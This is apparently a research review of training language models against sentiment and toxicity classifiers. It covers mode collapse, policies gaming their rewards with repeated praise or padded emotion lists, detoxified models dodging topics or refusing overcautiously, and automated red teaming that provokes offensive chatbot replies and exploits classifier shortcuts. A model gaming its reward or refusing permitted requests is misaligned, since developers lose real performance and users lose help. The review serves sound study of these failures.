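$$D_{KL}(\pi, \pi_0) = -H(\pi) - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}[\log \pi_0(x)]$$

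Here $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy. A KL penalty therefore rewards both variety and text that the original model is likely to write, while an entropy bonus rewards only variety. With an entropy bonus, the optimal policy is proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, as though the original model had given every string of tokens the same probability. Almost all strings of tokens are nonsense, so a policy can be highly varied without writing any sentences.

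With the KL penalty, the policy wrote readable English, but it often sounded like a customer review. Given a scene in which a character named Ailia rises to face a man named Gunnar, it continued with "I love this. I love this whole room." The classifier had learned from product reviews, where such statements are a good sign that the text is positive, but they can be out of place in a story.

Ziegler and colleagues also trained a reward model on 5,000 human comparisons, in which people picked the most positive and happy of four continuations. Labelers preferred the policy trained on this reward model to the one trained on the classifier for 77% of the excerpts. Labelers from the same company had also supplied the training comparisons, which may have favored the policy trained on them.

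Human labelers can also rely on shortcuts when they compare outputs. In a separate experiment on summarising news articles, the policy copied whole sentences from the article 98% of the time, and labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 84% of cases. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labelers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy.

### One fluent sentence, ten thousand times

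Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, 2020) compared four ways of training GPT-2 to produce text that a classifier labels "very positive". The reward was 1 if the text got the label and 0 otherwise. For each method, they counted how often the same text occurred in 10,000 outputs. The samples are cut to 15 tokens.

| Training method | Sample output | Copies |
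|---|---|---|
| Reward only | "This beautiful beautiful quality production quality high quality" | 1 |
| Reward multiplied by GPT-2's probability for the text | "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" | 10,000 |
| Reward minus a KL penalty | the same sentence about journalism | 4,418 |
| Reward minus a KL penalty | "Be the first to know. No one covers what is happening in our" | 3,560 |
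| Distribution matching | "This book is incredibly rich, entertaining, and extremely enjoyable" | 1 |

Training on the reward alone produced many different strings built from the same few words of praise. The second method favours text that GPT-2 is likely to write, which kept the output fluent. But it still maximises an average, so the best strategy is to write the most probable "very positive" text every time. This method is roughly the reverse of the entropy bonus, because it rewards likely text rather than variety.

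The result for the KL penalty is more surprising, because two texts made up 80% of the output and the optimum derived above should not collapse in this way. With a reward of 0 or 1, the optimum multiplies the probability of every "very positive" text by the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$, so these texts keep the relative frequencies they had in GPT-2, whatever the value of $\beta$. GPT-2 is very unlikely to have written the sentence about journalism in 44% of its "very positive" texts, so training probably failed to reach the optimum.

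Khalifa and colleagues, who took this method from the 2019 paper, report that it was unstable. Ziegler and colleagues also measured a gap between their policies and the estimated optimum after two million continuations, although longer training mostly closed it. Researchers may also spend less effort tuning a rival's method than their own.

Distribution matching first defines the collection of texts that the policy should produce. In this case, it is GPT-2's own output with everything that isn't "very positive" removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled. Training then minimises the cross-entropy between this target $p$ and the policy:

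$$-\sum_x p(x) \log \pi(x)$$

Suppose the target consists of two texts, each with probability 0.5. Under plain reward maximisation, a policy that writes both equally often earns the same reward as one that writes the first 99% of the time. The cross-entropy is 0.69 for the first policy and 2.31 for the second, because the second policy writes one of the texts only 1% of the time. If it never wrote that text, the cross-entropy would be infinite.

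Khalifa and colleagues ran 17 experiments of this kind. Nine required the output to contain a particular word, four required a word from a topic list, and four required a particular label from a classifier. On average, training on reward alone reached the maximum reward early, but the model moved very far from GPT-2 and became repetitive. Training with a KL penalty produced slightly more reward than distribution matching but less varied text. Distribution matching stayed closest to GPT-2 and had the best diversity scores overall, but some of its outputs still missed the requirement when training ended.

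Closeness to GPT-2 was one of the main measures of quality, which favours a method designed to stay close to GPT-2. The counts of identical outputs are stronger evidence because they don't depend on that measure.

### A higher average score

In *Are PPO-ed Language Models Hackable?*, Anand and Getzen (2024) trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, using a DistilBERT sentiment classifier as the reward, along with a KL penalty. They had already fine-tuned both models on a collection of 50,000 reviews. Training raised the average score on held-out prompts from 0.27 to 0.80. The policy could have reached 0.80 with varied praise, repeated praise or a few stock reviews, and the average doesn't show which. Because the same classifier provided the reward and measured the result, the increase also can't show whether readers would find the reviews more positive.

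Training hardly changed the policy's weights. Nearly all the modified weight vectors kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with their original values, so they rotated by at most about 1.1 degrees. The vectors that Anand and Getzen had identified as promoting words such as "useless", "mediocre" and "worthless" were also almost unchanged. The policy had therefore kept much of what it needs to write a negative review, but used it less. Small changes to the weights can add up to large changes in the output, so inspecting the weights is a poor way to check for collapse.

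### The wedding parties

A well-known anecdote describes a milder collapse. The earliest written version appears to be in *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 post by the pseudonymous writer Janus. According to the post, OpenAI accidentally trained a GPT model for too long against a reward model for positive sentiment when Paul Christiano, one of the researchers on the 2019 paper, worked there. The model's continuations ended up describing a wedding party whatever the prompt. The transition usually made sense, but at least once the model inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about one.

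The account is second-hand. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published the model, its outputs or the training settings, so nobody outside the company can check how often the weddings appeared. It is also unclear whether the reward came from a classifier trained on reviews or a model trained on human comparisons, since OpenAI had used both.

This explanation is plausible, though. Suppose the original model includes a wedding party in one of every 10,000 stories, and those stories score 3 points higher than others. Under the formula for the optimum, a wedding party would appear in 0.2% of stories at $\beta = 1$ but in 99% at $\beta = 0.22$. Wedding stories could score higher because weddings are unusually happy events, or because a weak classifier assigns higher confidence to weddings than to other happy events.

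The 2019 paper describes a similar, better-documented case. One night, a bug reversed the sign of the reward but still kept the policy close to natural language. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the policy learned to write only fluent, sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The team discovered this after training had finished.

Neither case shows that training on human feedback generally makes models repetitive. The same post originally attributed repetitive answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-002 to this kind of training, then added a correction that OpenAI had trained the model by another method. A reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, compared models on four prompts and found that the base model did not consistently have higher entropy. The base model more often produced loops of three or four repeated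 sentences.

### Which failures are the classifier's fault

The policies in these experiments failed in three ways: they repeated praise words, produced fluent text that always had the same content, or produced meaningless text. A single policy can fail in more than one of these ways. For example, the string about sound that "flowed instantly" followed every opening, repeats words and means almost nothing.

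Repeated praise is the best evidence of a lexical shortcut. A reader can tell that "beautiful beautiful quality production" is meant as praise, but would be unlikely to group it with a coherent, enthusiastic review. A classifier that gives both the top label is probably responding to the words and not to how they fit together. This is consistent with earlier experiments, in which appending words or swapping a single word changed verdicts.

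A model can produce fluent but identical content even when the classifier makes no error. A reader who saw the sentence about journalism once might agree that it is positive, and would notice the problem only by comparing many outputs. Korbak and colleagues argue that collapse would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. If one story were the best, the policy would produce it every time, though few people want to hear only one story.

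A classifier can still influence which content is favored. "Be the first to know" reads more like an advertisement than strong praise, so its label may be wrong, although the rest of the text could have justified it.

One objection is that in some tasks, such as translation or summarisation, a user may want only the best output for each text. Korbak and colleagues reply that a spread of probabilities is still useful because it shows how uncertain the model is, and that the single most probable output is often poor. The objection also doesn't apply when a policy gives the same continuation to different prompts, as in the experiment without a KL penalty.

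The cause of the lost meaning is harder to identify. Ziegler and colleagues' classifier was trained on real reviews, and people rarely write reviews like "Liam! Love this ride instantly tightly". Its 99.97% score for such text is badly overconfident, much like the scores found by gradient search. But coherence is separate from sentiment, and a person asked only about sentiment might also call the phrase positive. Ziegler and colleagues relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent, so removing it also removed part of the task's definition.

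### Models that list every emotion

*AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a formula as the reward instead of a learned classifier. It trained a model to name the emotions of the person in a video clip, without limiting it to a fixed set of words. The reward measured how well the model's words matched human labels, with synonyms grouped together so that "happy" could match "joyful". Adding synonyms did not affect the score, but each further emotion gave the model another chance to match a label. The model learned to write long lists of emotion words.

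To discourage this, Lian and colleagues multiplied the reward by a penalty whenever the model listed more words than the human labels contained. They tested three versions. For a clip with three labels and nine predicted words, the penalties work out as follows:

| Penalty when the model lists $n$ words for $m$ labels | Factor for $n = 9$, $m = 3$ | Score on the emotion test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 68.39 |
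| $\log m / \log n$ | 0.50 | 68.05 |
| $m / n$ | 0.33 | 67.79 |
| $1/(n - m + 1)$ | 0.14 | 67.60 |

All three penalties stopped the long lists and lowered the score by less than one point, so most of the extra words had done little to improve recognition. The true drop may be even smaller, because the test used the same kind of metric that the long lists had inflated. The strictest penalty made the reward decline during training, so Lian and colleagues recommend the other two.

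In this failure, as in repeated praise, the model produced more of whatever raised its score. But this reward used no learned word weights, so a reward can encourage padding even without a lexical shortcut in a classifier. Replacing the classifier with an explicit formula would not necessarily prevent padding.

### How well the remedies work

A KL penalty prevents nonsense much better than it prevents narrow content. Suppose the policy writes only texts with a certain property, but otherwise keeps the original model's relative probabilities. If the original model produces such texts with probability $q$, the KL divergence is $-\ln q$, however long the texts are. For example, if the original model includes a wedding in one story out of 10,000, a policy that includes one in every story has a KL divergence of 9.2 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). A policy that always writes the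 same string of 24 tokens, each with a probability of one in 1,000 under the original model, has a KL divergence of 166 nats.

In their experiments with human comparisons, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a divergence of 10 nats on the sentiment task. A divergence that large allows a policy to write only a kind of text that the original model produces once in 22,000 continuations. Of the nine randomly chosen continuations they published from the policy trained on human comparisons, seven mention someone smiling, compared with none of the nine from the original model. The policy's text seems to have become narrower in content while staying fluent, though nine samples are few and smiles are a reasonable response to a request for happy text.

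A target like 10 nats is difficult to hit because training runs with the same $\beta$ can end at quite different distances from the original model. Ziegler and colleagues therefore adjusted $\beta$ automatically during training, raising it when the divergence was above the target and lowering it when the divergence was below, by at most 2% at each step.

The penalty also discourages useful changes. In *AffectGPT-R1*, a February 2026 paper on the same emotion task, Lian and colleagues removed the penalty because it was limiting performance. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) make a similar objection to penalties on the probability of each token. They instead penalise answers whose internal representation in the reward model is far from those of the original model's answers, so the policy can change its wording as long as the representation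 stays in the usual range.

Stopping early limits how far the policy can drift, but the developer can't tell when to stop from the training reward, which can keep rising while the text gets worse. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes an experiment in which the policy trains against one preference model while a second model also scores it. If only the first score keeps rising, the policy is probably exploiting errors specific to that model. For sentiment, the second classifier should be trained on different data, because two classifiers trained on the same reviews can share a shortcut, and exploiting it would raise both scores.

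Miao and colleagues offer another warning sign, the share of answers that are statistical outliers compared with the original model's answers. This measure might miss a policy that always writes about weddings, because each story could look normal on its own. A developer can catch that more easily by reading the policy's answers to a range of prompts side by side, or by counting duplicates, as Khalifa and colleagues did.

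Diversity terms help only if they measure the right kind of variety. The entropy bonus led to differently worded gibberish. A penalty on similarity between outputs would discourage exact copies, but a policy might avoid the penalty by changing only the names of the bride and groom.

Distribution matching is the most promising of these remedies because it specifies how often each kind of text should appear. Suppose that genuine praise makes up 20% of the original model's output and repeated praise 0.1%, and that the classifier accepts both. In the target distribution, repeated praise is 0.001/0.201, or 0.5%, of the text. The classifier still wrongly accepts repeated praise, but training does not reward the policy for producing more of it than that. Removing the remaining 0.5% would require a classifier that rejects repeated praise.

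## Training language models against a toxicity classifier

Developers lower a toxicity score to make a language model less abusive, and raise it to find out what provokes a chatbot into abuse.

### Lowering the score

Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, trained a small GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to continue sentences without toxic language. The prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings from web pages, 22,000 of them toxic. A BERT classifier trained on Civil Comments gave positive rewards for non-toxic continuations and negative rewards for toxic ones. They used a KL penalty intended to keep the policy within 18 nats of the original model, for continuations of up to 20 tokens.

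Faal and colleagues tried to keep the classifier from relying on identity terms. They trained it to predict toxicity along with the type of abuse and the genders, religions, ethnic groups and sexual orientations a comment mentions. This raised its F1 on toxicity from 0.77 to 0.89. But they don't report false positives on comments with identity terms, and they didn't train a second policy with the simpler classifier, so the benefit to the policy is unknown. They also left out every comment that some raters, but fewer than half, called toxic. That removed about 22% of the collection, including most of the borderline cases.

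To judge the result, they used Perspective instead of the reward classifier. The policy continued each of 4,000 test prompts 20 times.

| Measure | Prompts | Original GPT-2 | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score among the 20 continuations, averaged over prompts | toxic | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| | non-toxic | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more | toxic | 70.0% | 4.0% |
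| | non-toxic | 23.4% | 0.5% |

In the lower half of the table, a prompt fails if at least one of its 20 continuations is toxic. If all toxic prompts were equally likely to produce a toxic continuation, a 70% failure rate would mean that about 6% of individual continuations were toxic, and a 4% failure rate would mean about 0.2%.

Perspective is not a fully independent measure, because Jigsaw may have trained it on text similar to Civil Comments. Faal and colleagues don't report how the reward classifier scored the final outputs, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on which classifier scores them. They report no human ratings either.

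### Avoiding words and topics

If single words drive a classifier's score, a language model can lower the score most easily by avoiding those words. In an invented example, every continuation is harmless, but 10% mention a religious minority. The classifier scores those at 0.30 and the others at 0.05. The reward is 1 minus the score, and the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ is 0.1. The optimal policy divides the odds of mentioning the minority by $e^{0.25/0.1}$, or about 12, so mentions fall from 10% of continuations to 0.9%. The penalty does little to prevent this because the KL divergence is only 0.07 nats.

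The same reasoning applies to words about sex, violence, illness and discrimination. The policy could also keep the topic and find wording that scores low, but such wording may be rare in the original model's output and so incur a larger penalty for diverging from that model. The reward also keeps rising after a text is already harmless. If the score is continuous, lowering it from 0.2 to 0.05 still increases the reward, so training favours the blandest text over merely acceptable text.

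The published samples fit this explanation. For the opening "Two Asian girls are talking about", the original GPT-2 produced text about sex, drug use and violence, while the trained policy produced text about "the film itself, the studio and the remaining key players in the project". For other openings, the policy produced text about a team's budget, a growing company and a podcast. Its sentences are mostly grammatical but vague, and some hardly follow from the prompt. One continuation does address its subject, describing a man's disrespect for a Black woman as disturbing. Five samples are too few to show how often the policy changed the subject.

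Removing the KL penalty made the text much worse. Three of the five samples ended by repeating a fragment such as "cour" or "Recomm", and a fourth repeated "with the relationship".

Faal and colleagues also tested prompts taken from the openings of Wikipedia sentences about different groups. The table gives the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation out of 20, again as scored by Perspective, and the perplexity of the text. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text's words, and very high values often indicate broken text.

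| Prompts about | Toxic, before | Toxic, after | Perplexity, before | Perplexity, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 52.5% | 2.2% | 71.2 | 77.7 |
| Men | 43.4% | 2.0% | 73.5 | 76.2 |
| European Americans | 37.4% | 1.8% | 83.6 | 83.3 |
| African Americans | 44.7% | 1.8% | 83.4 | 78.2 |
| Asian Americans | 37.5% | 3.4% | 81.4 | 78.7 |
| Latino Americans | 43.0% | 2.0% | 81.1 | 74.2 |
| Religions | 45.3% | 2.0% | 71.2 | 95.1 |

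Toxicity fell sharply for every group, and fluency clearly worsened only for religion. The "before" values for women and religions are identical to two decimal places, which may be a copying error, but 95.1 is still the highest perplexity in the table. Lower perplexity isn't necessarily better, since stock phrases are also easy to predict. Faal and colleagues say diversity stayed comparable to GPT-2's, but the table they cite for this contains only perplexity.

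None of these figures measures whether the model avoids writing about the group named in the prompt. A continuation that changes the subject gets a low toxicity score and normal perplexity. Faal and colleagues cite two 2021 studies in which other detoxification methods reduced models' coverage of marginalised groups and their dialects, but they don't count how often their own model writes about such groups.

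Refusing to answer is a chatbot's equivalent of changing the subject. Miao and colleagues include overly cautious replies among their examples of reward hacking, although their rewards came from general preference models, not toxicity classifiers.

Adding a reward for preserving meaning can discourage avoidance. *Text Detoxification* (2025) describes training a model to rewrite toxic sentences. The reward combines a BERT classifier's probability that the rewrite is non-toxic with a measure of how similar its meaning is to the original's. A rewrite that changed the subject to a film studio would score low on similarity. This method needs an original text for comparison, which an open-ended continuation doesn't have.

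### Scoring sentence by sentence

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) reports using Perspective itself as the reward. In one version, the policy received 1 minus the score of the whole text. In another, it received a reward after each sentence $y_j$, equal to the fall in the score $s$ since the previous sentence:

$$r_j = s(y_1,\dots,y_{j-1}) - s(y_1,\dots,y_j)$$

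The sentence-level rewards add up to the score of the empty text minus the score of the full text, because the intermediate scores cancel. Both versions therefore rank complete texts in the same order and carry over the same shortcuts. The sentence-level version reached lower toxicity in fewer training steps and kept the text more fluent, presumably because its rewards identified more precisely which sentence had raised the score. It can also reward a harmless sentence for following an insult, if the extra words lower the toxicity score as they did in the 2018 attacks on Perspective.

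### When the average hides rare insults

A policy learns mainly from texts it writes. If it swears once in a million outputs and each training step uses 500 outputs, it produces an example of swearing about once every 2,000 steps. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) tested a remedy in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*. They trained a second language model to write low-reward texts that the policy might produce, then trained the policy to make those texts less likely.

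In their smallest experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained DistilGPT2, a compact version of GPT-2, to continue the single prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens. The reward was a toxicity classifier's output for "non-toxic". They judged the result by the probability that the model would produce at least one of 19 listed tokens, mostly swear words. They could calculate this probability exactly because the outputs were so short.

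Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered that probability quickly at first, then made little further progress. The new method lowered it much further. The average reward was nearly the same for every method, so the difference was visible only with the word list. However, the word list misses insults without swear words. In two larger experiments, Zhao and colleagues trained on general reward models, and the new method improved the results there too. But they counted an output as bad if the same reward model scored it below a threshold, so the evaluation was no longer independent of the reward used in training.

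Near the end of the small experiment, the policy typically produced "member member" and "contributor contributor". Zhao and colleagues attribute the repetition to a quirk of the toxicity classifier and the lack of any penalty for unnatural text. With a strong KL penalty, the outputs included "good man", "world leader" and "college professor".

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* reports a smaller loss of fluency. The 2025 paper used direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected texts without reinforcement learning, and one version used a text-based toxicity classifier. Toxicity fell substantially from a starting rate of 0.23, while perplexity on text like the training data rose only from 39 to 41. The experiment used one random seed. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts existing text, so it is weak evidence of whether the model's own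 writing had become bland.

Detoxification is still a common test of new training methods. *RL-IF* (2026) uses it to evaluate a way of filtering training samples. *Dr. Post-Training* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses one hate-speech classifier as the reward and a separate one as the judge.

### Raising the score

Red teaming means testing a system by looking for inputs that make it misbehave. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, automated this for a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. Another copy of Gopher was the policy and wrote questions. The chatbot answered, and a smaller version of Gopher, trained on conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots, estimated the probability $r$ that the answer was offensive. The reward was

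$$-\ln(1 - r)$$

This is 0.69 when $r$ is 0.5 and 4.6 when $r$ is 0.99, so the policy gains most from answers that the classifier flags with high confidence. Because the classifier scores the chatbot's answer, the policy has to find questions that the chatbot answers badly and can't raise its reward just by writing offensive text itself.

Perez and colleagues gave the KL penalty a weight $\alpha$ and the reward objective a weight $1 - \alpha$. They compared three values of $\alpha$ with simpler methods and with questions written by paid human testers. They used Self-BLEU to measure similarity between questions. It is based on the word sequences a question shares with other questions, so higher values mean less variety.

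| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Distinct three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, prompted to list questions | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Gopher, fine-tuned on questions that had worked | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, $\alpha = 0.4$ | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, $\alpha = 0.35$ | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, $\alpha = 0.3$ | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
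| Human testers | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

At $\alpha = 0.4$, the policy had a slightly higher success rate than the human testers, and its questions were about as varied. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.3 tripled the success rate, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", in variations on what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. Even if every question without the word had drawn an offensive reply, 48% of the offensive replies would still have come from questions that contained it.

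A developer who wants to fix the chatbot learns little from finding the same weakness thousands of times. Simple prompting succeeded far less often, but Perez and colleagues could easily use it to generate 500,000 questions. These produced 18,444 offensive replies, including insults, sexual remarks and jokes about disabled people.

The percentages come from the same classifier that supplied the reward. Its accuracy on its test data was 84.5%, and training favours questions whose replies it wrongly labels offensive. Some published replies about invisibility mention spying on people or getting away with things, which a reader might find unpleasant rather than offensive. Without human ratings of the replies from each method, it is unclear how much of the rise from 3.7% to 42.3% comes from replies that people would also call offensive.

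Perez and colleagues found one shortcut in the classifier. It initially rated questions offensive 3.5 times as often as replies. In its training conversations, a person always spoke first and tried to provoke the chatbot, so odd-numbered turns were 3.5 times as likely to be offensive. The classifier had learned to treat a remark's position as evidence that it was offensive. Putting "Hello" before each question moved the question to an even-numbered turn, and the share of questions rated offensive fell by a factor of 3.5. A search for suspicious words would have missed this shortcut because it didn't depend on the words in the remark.

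### Why later work added diversity terms

When each question is rewarded separately, repeating an idea earns the same reward as finding a new one. *No Offense Taken* (2023) repeats the approach with GPT-2. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate of its best policy, the share of questions that drew offensive replies, from 42.1% to 68.9%. It also raised Self-BLEU from 51.0 to 59.5, the highest of any method tested. Starting from a weaker policy, reinforcement learning raised the success rate only from 3.7% to 4.2%, while Self-BLEU fell from 45.0 to 38.8. More training therefore did not always reduce variety, which fell only in the run where the success rate rose sharply.

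Later methods therefore add a reward for differing from earlier questions, or train the policy to ask each question with a frequency proportional to its reward. The second approach resembles distribution matching, since a question with half the reward of another still appears half as often.

Neither approach corrects the classifier. According to *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024), policies trained with a novelty reward still exploited a RoBERTa toxicity classifier when the target was a chatbot with safety training. The researchers switched to Llama Guard for such targets.

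Safety training makes this problem worse because real failures become rarer than classifier errors. Suppose a chatbot gives a toxic reply to one question in 10,000, and the classifier wrongly flags one harmless reply in 100. Then about 99% of flagged replies are harmless. A policy that learns to produce more flagged replies will mostly learn to trigger the classifier's errors, and a novelty reward may only make it find more kinds of errors.

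### Many harmless texts, few offensive ones

The KL divergence shows how different the two tasks are. Of the questions that Gopher wrote from a simple prompt, 3.7% drew an offensive reply. A policy that dropped those questions and kept the others in their original proportions would have a divergence of −ln 0.963, or 0.04 nats. A policy that asked only the questions that drew offensive replies would have a divergence of −ln 0.037, or 3.3 nats.

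A model can avoid toxicity and still produce a huge range of text. Even if half of GPT-2's continuations were toxic, removing them would require a divergence of only 0.69 nats from the original model, far below Faal and colleagues' target of 18. The policy can still become bland, though avoiding toxicity doesn't require it, because a word-driven reward keeps favouring safer words and a loose penalty lets the policy move further from GPT-2. The text can stay fluent and varied in wording while losing whole topics, and perplexity and toxicity scores don't measure that loss.

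Maximising toxicity leaves far fewer solutions than minimising it, and a policy that has found a reliable pattern gains little from finding another. The damage is also easier to see because the same words recur. But the shortage of solutions only partly explains the repetition. Gopher had already generated more than 18,000 questions that worked, so the policy could have kept far more variety.

The contrast also depends on the KL penalty. Without one, both Faal and colleagues' policy and the two-token policy became repetitive while lowering toxicity. The second model in the two-token experiment, which was trained to raise toxicity, typically wrote the same nouns followed by a vulgar word. With a strong penalty, both models wrote more varied text. Minimisation therefore typically fails by producing bland text only when a penalty keeps the text readable.

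A fair comparison would require training the same policy twice, once to lower the toxicity score and once to raise it, with the same classifier, prompts and final KL divergence. Faal and colleagues scored the policy's own text, while Perez and colleagues scored another model's reply, so we can't tell from their results whether a difference comes from the direction of training or from the setup. To measure avoidance, one could start from prompts that name no group and count how often the policy mentions each group before and after training. Human readers could then judge whether the remaining mentions are informative or merely polite, and whether the replies that received the highest toxicity scores are offensive at all.

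## Toxicity classifiers as filters and as measuring tools

Most developers who use a toxicity classifier use it to remove flagged text before training, to block or steer what a finished model writes, or to grade models by how often it flags their output, and never make its score a reward. Hartmann and colleagues sorted 223 of the 241 papers in their survey by how researchers used Perspective (the other 18 were critiques). Researchers filtered training data with it in 29 papers, graded language models with it in 61, tested it as a detector in 83, and measured abuse in online discussions with it in 50.

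### The banned words behind C4

The simplest filter is a list of banned words. C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a collection of English web pages used to train T5 and other language models. Its builders discarded every page that contained any word on a public list, originally made to keep a search engine from suggesting "bad" words. The list includes "sex" and "porn" as well as slurs. This filter works like a classifier that gives each listed word a weight so large that the rest of the page can't change the result.

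In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared C4 with a version built without the word list. The list removed 30 million of 395 million pages, which was 8% of the pages but 21% of the text. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, and the remaining ones about 430. A long page has more chances to contain a listed word, so its length as well as its content affects whether it is removed.

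Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered medicine, science, law and politics. Among identity terms, those for sexual orientation were most strongly associated with removal. In a sample of 50 removed pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not offensive or not sexual, and several discussed subjects like same-sex marriage. The list therefore correctly removed most of these pages if the aim was to exclude sexual material, though the sample is small.

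The differences by dialect were larger. The list removed 42% of the pages that a dialect model classified as African-American English, 32% of those it classified as Hispanic-aligned English, and 6.2% of those it classified as white-aligned English. The model was trained on tweets, so it may misclassify some web pages. African-American English makes up 0.07% of pages in C4 and would make up only about 0.11% without the list, so the list isn't the main reason it is rare there.

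Later corpora apply similar rules to web addresses and whole sites. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a filter that uses only a page's address. It blocks 4.6 million domains and also scores each address by the listed words in it, weighted by severity. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a filter that blocks an entire site if more than 0.5% of its pages contain banned expressions. The corpus's builders accepted that this would block many harmless sites because they cared more about keeping harmful text out.

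### Models trained on filtered text

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of C4 to measure how filtering affects a model. They started from a version without the word list, scored every document with Perspective and removed those above a threshold. For one model they applied the word list instead, and for another they used an inverse filter, which removed the *least* toxic documents.

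They then tested how often Perspective gave a model's continuations a high toxicity score. They also trained each model further on labelled examples and tested how well it detected toxicity and answered questions. The table gives average changes relative to the model trained on all the text.

| Text removed | Text kept | Toxic output | Toxicity detection | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
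| Perspective score above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Perspective score above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Perspective score above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Perspective score above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Pages with a listed word | 79% | −25.6% | −1.8% | – |
| Least toxic documents | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |

The word list removed 21% of the text and reduced toxic output about as much as a Perspective threshold of 0.7, which removed 14%. This comparison is biased towards Perspective because Perspective also scored the output. The detection results don't have this bias because they come from separate labelled collections.

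A model trained on little abusive text has fewer examples to help it recognise abuse. Most of the drop at the 0.3 threshold came from DynaHate, a collection of deliberately difficult examples, where the fourth-round score fell from 84.2 to 75.6. The smaller differences in the table could be noise, because Longpre and colleagues generally trained only one model per version. But toxic output and toxicity detection also fell when they filtered the Pile, a second corpus.

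Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that question answering may have declined only because the training set was smaller. However, a filter for low-quality text improved question answering by 2.5% while removing 9% of C4, so what a filter removes matters as well as how much. Toxicity filters are likely to remove books, which have the most profane and sexual content in the Pile but also score well on quality.

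Hartmann and colleagues cite a finding that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of its input, a limit that Jigsaw's documentation omits. A developer who used Perspective to filter whole web pages would therefore have kept or removed each page based only on its opening.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that a model should see some toxic text so that developers can suppress toxicity more precisely later. A network has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different features overlap. For a feature with direction $v_i$ (a vector of length 1), they define its entanglement as its largest overlap with any other feature:

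$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

If toxicity has an entanglement of 0.8, pushing the network one unit away from toxicity also moves some other feature by 0.8 of a unit. In a toy network with 12 features in four dimensions, the entanglement of rare features fell as Li and colleagues added more examples of them.

They then trained a series of 1-billion-parameter language models on the same amount of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for unrestricted discussion. 4chan made up between 0 and 25% of the training data. A simple classifier applied to a model's internal activations recognised toxic text more accurately when the model was trained with 25% 4chan than with none. The average gain was about one percentage point, but more parts of the network reached high accuracy.

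To detoxify the models, Li and colleagues shifted the activations of 30 attention heads away from the toxic direction during text generation. They also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO). The table gives Perspective's toxicity scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the loss on ordinary web text, where lower is better.

| Training text | Detoxification | Toxicity, ToxiGen prompts | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
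|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| C4 only | DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| With 10% 4chan | none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| With 10% 4chan | weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| With 10% 4chan | medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| With 10% 4chan | DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

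The model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the C4 model before detoxification but less toxic after weak steering, with almost no increase in loss. Beyond 10% 4chan text, the benefit of steering shrank. With stronger steering, the 4chan model's advantage depended on the prompts. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the C4 model gave similar losses, but the 4chan model was less toxic only on the ToxiGen prompts. The DPO results support the argument on both sets of prompts.

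Li and colleagues also attacked the models with an automated search for prompts that draw out harmful answers. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46% of 200 prompts against the C4 model and 38.5% against the 4chan model, a difference that could be due to chance.

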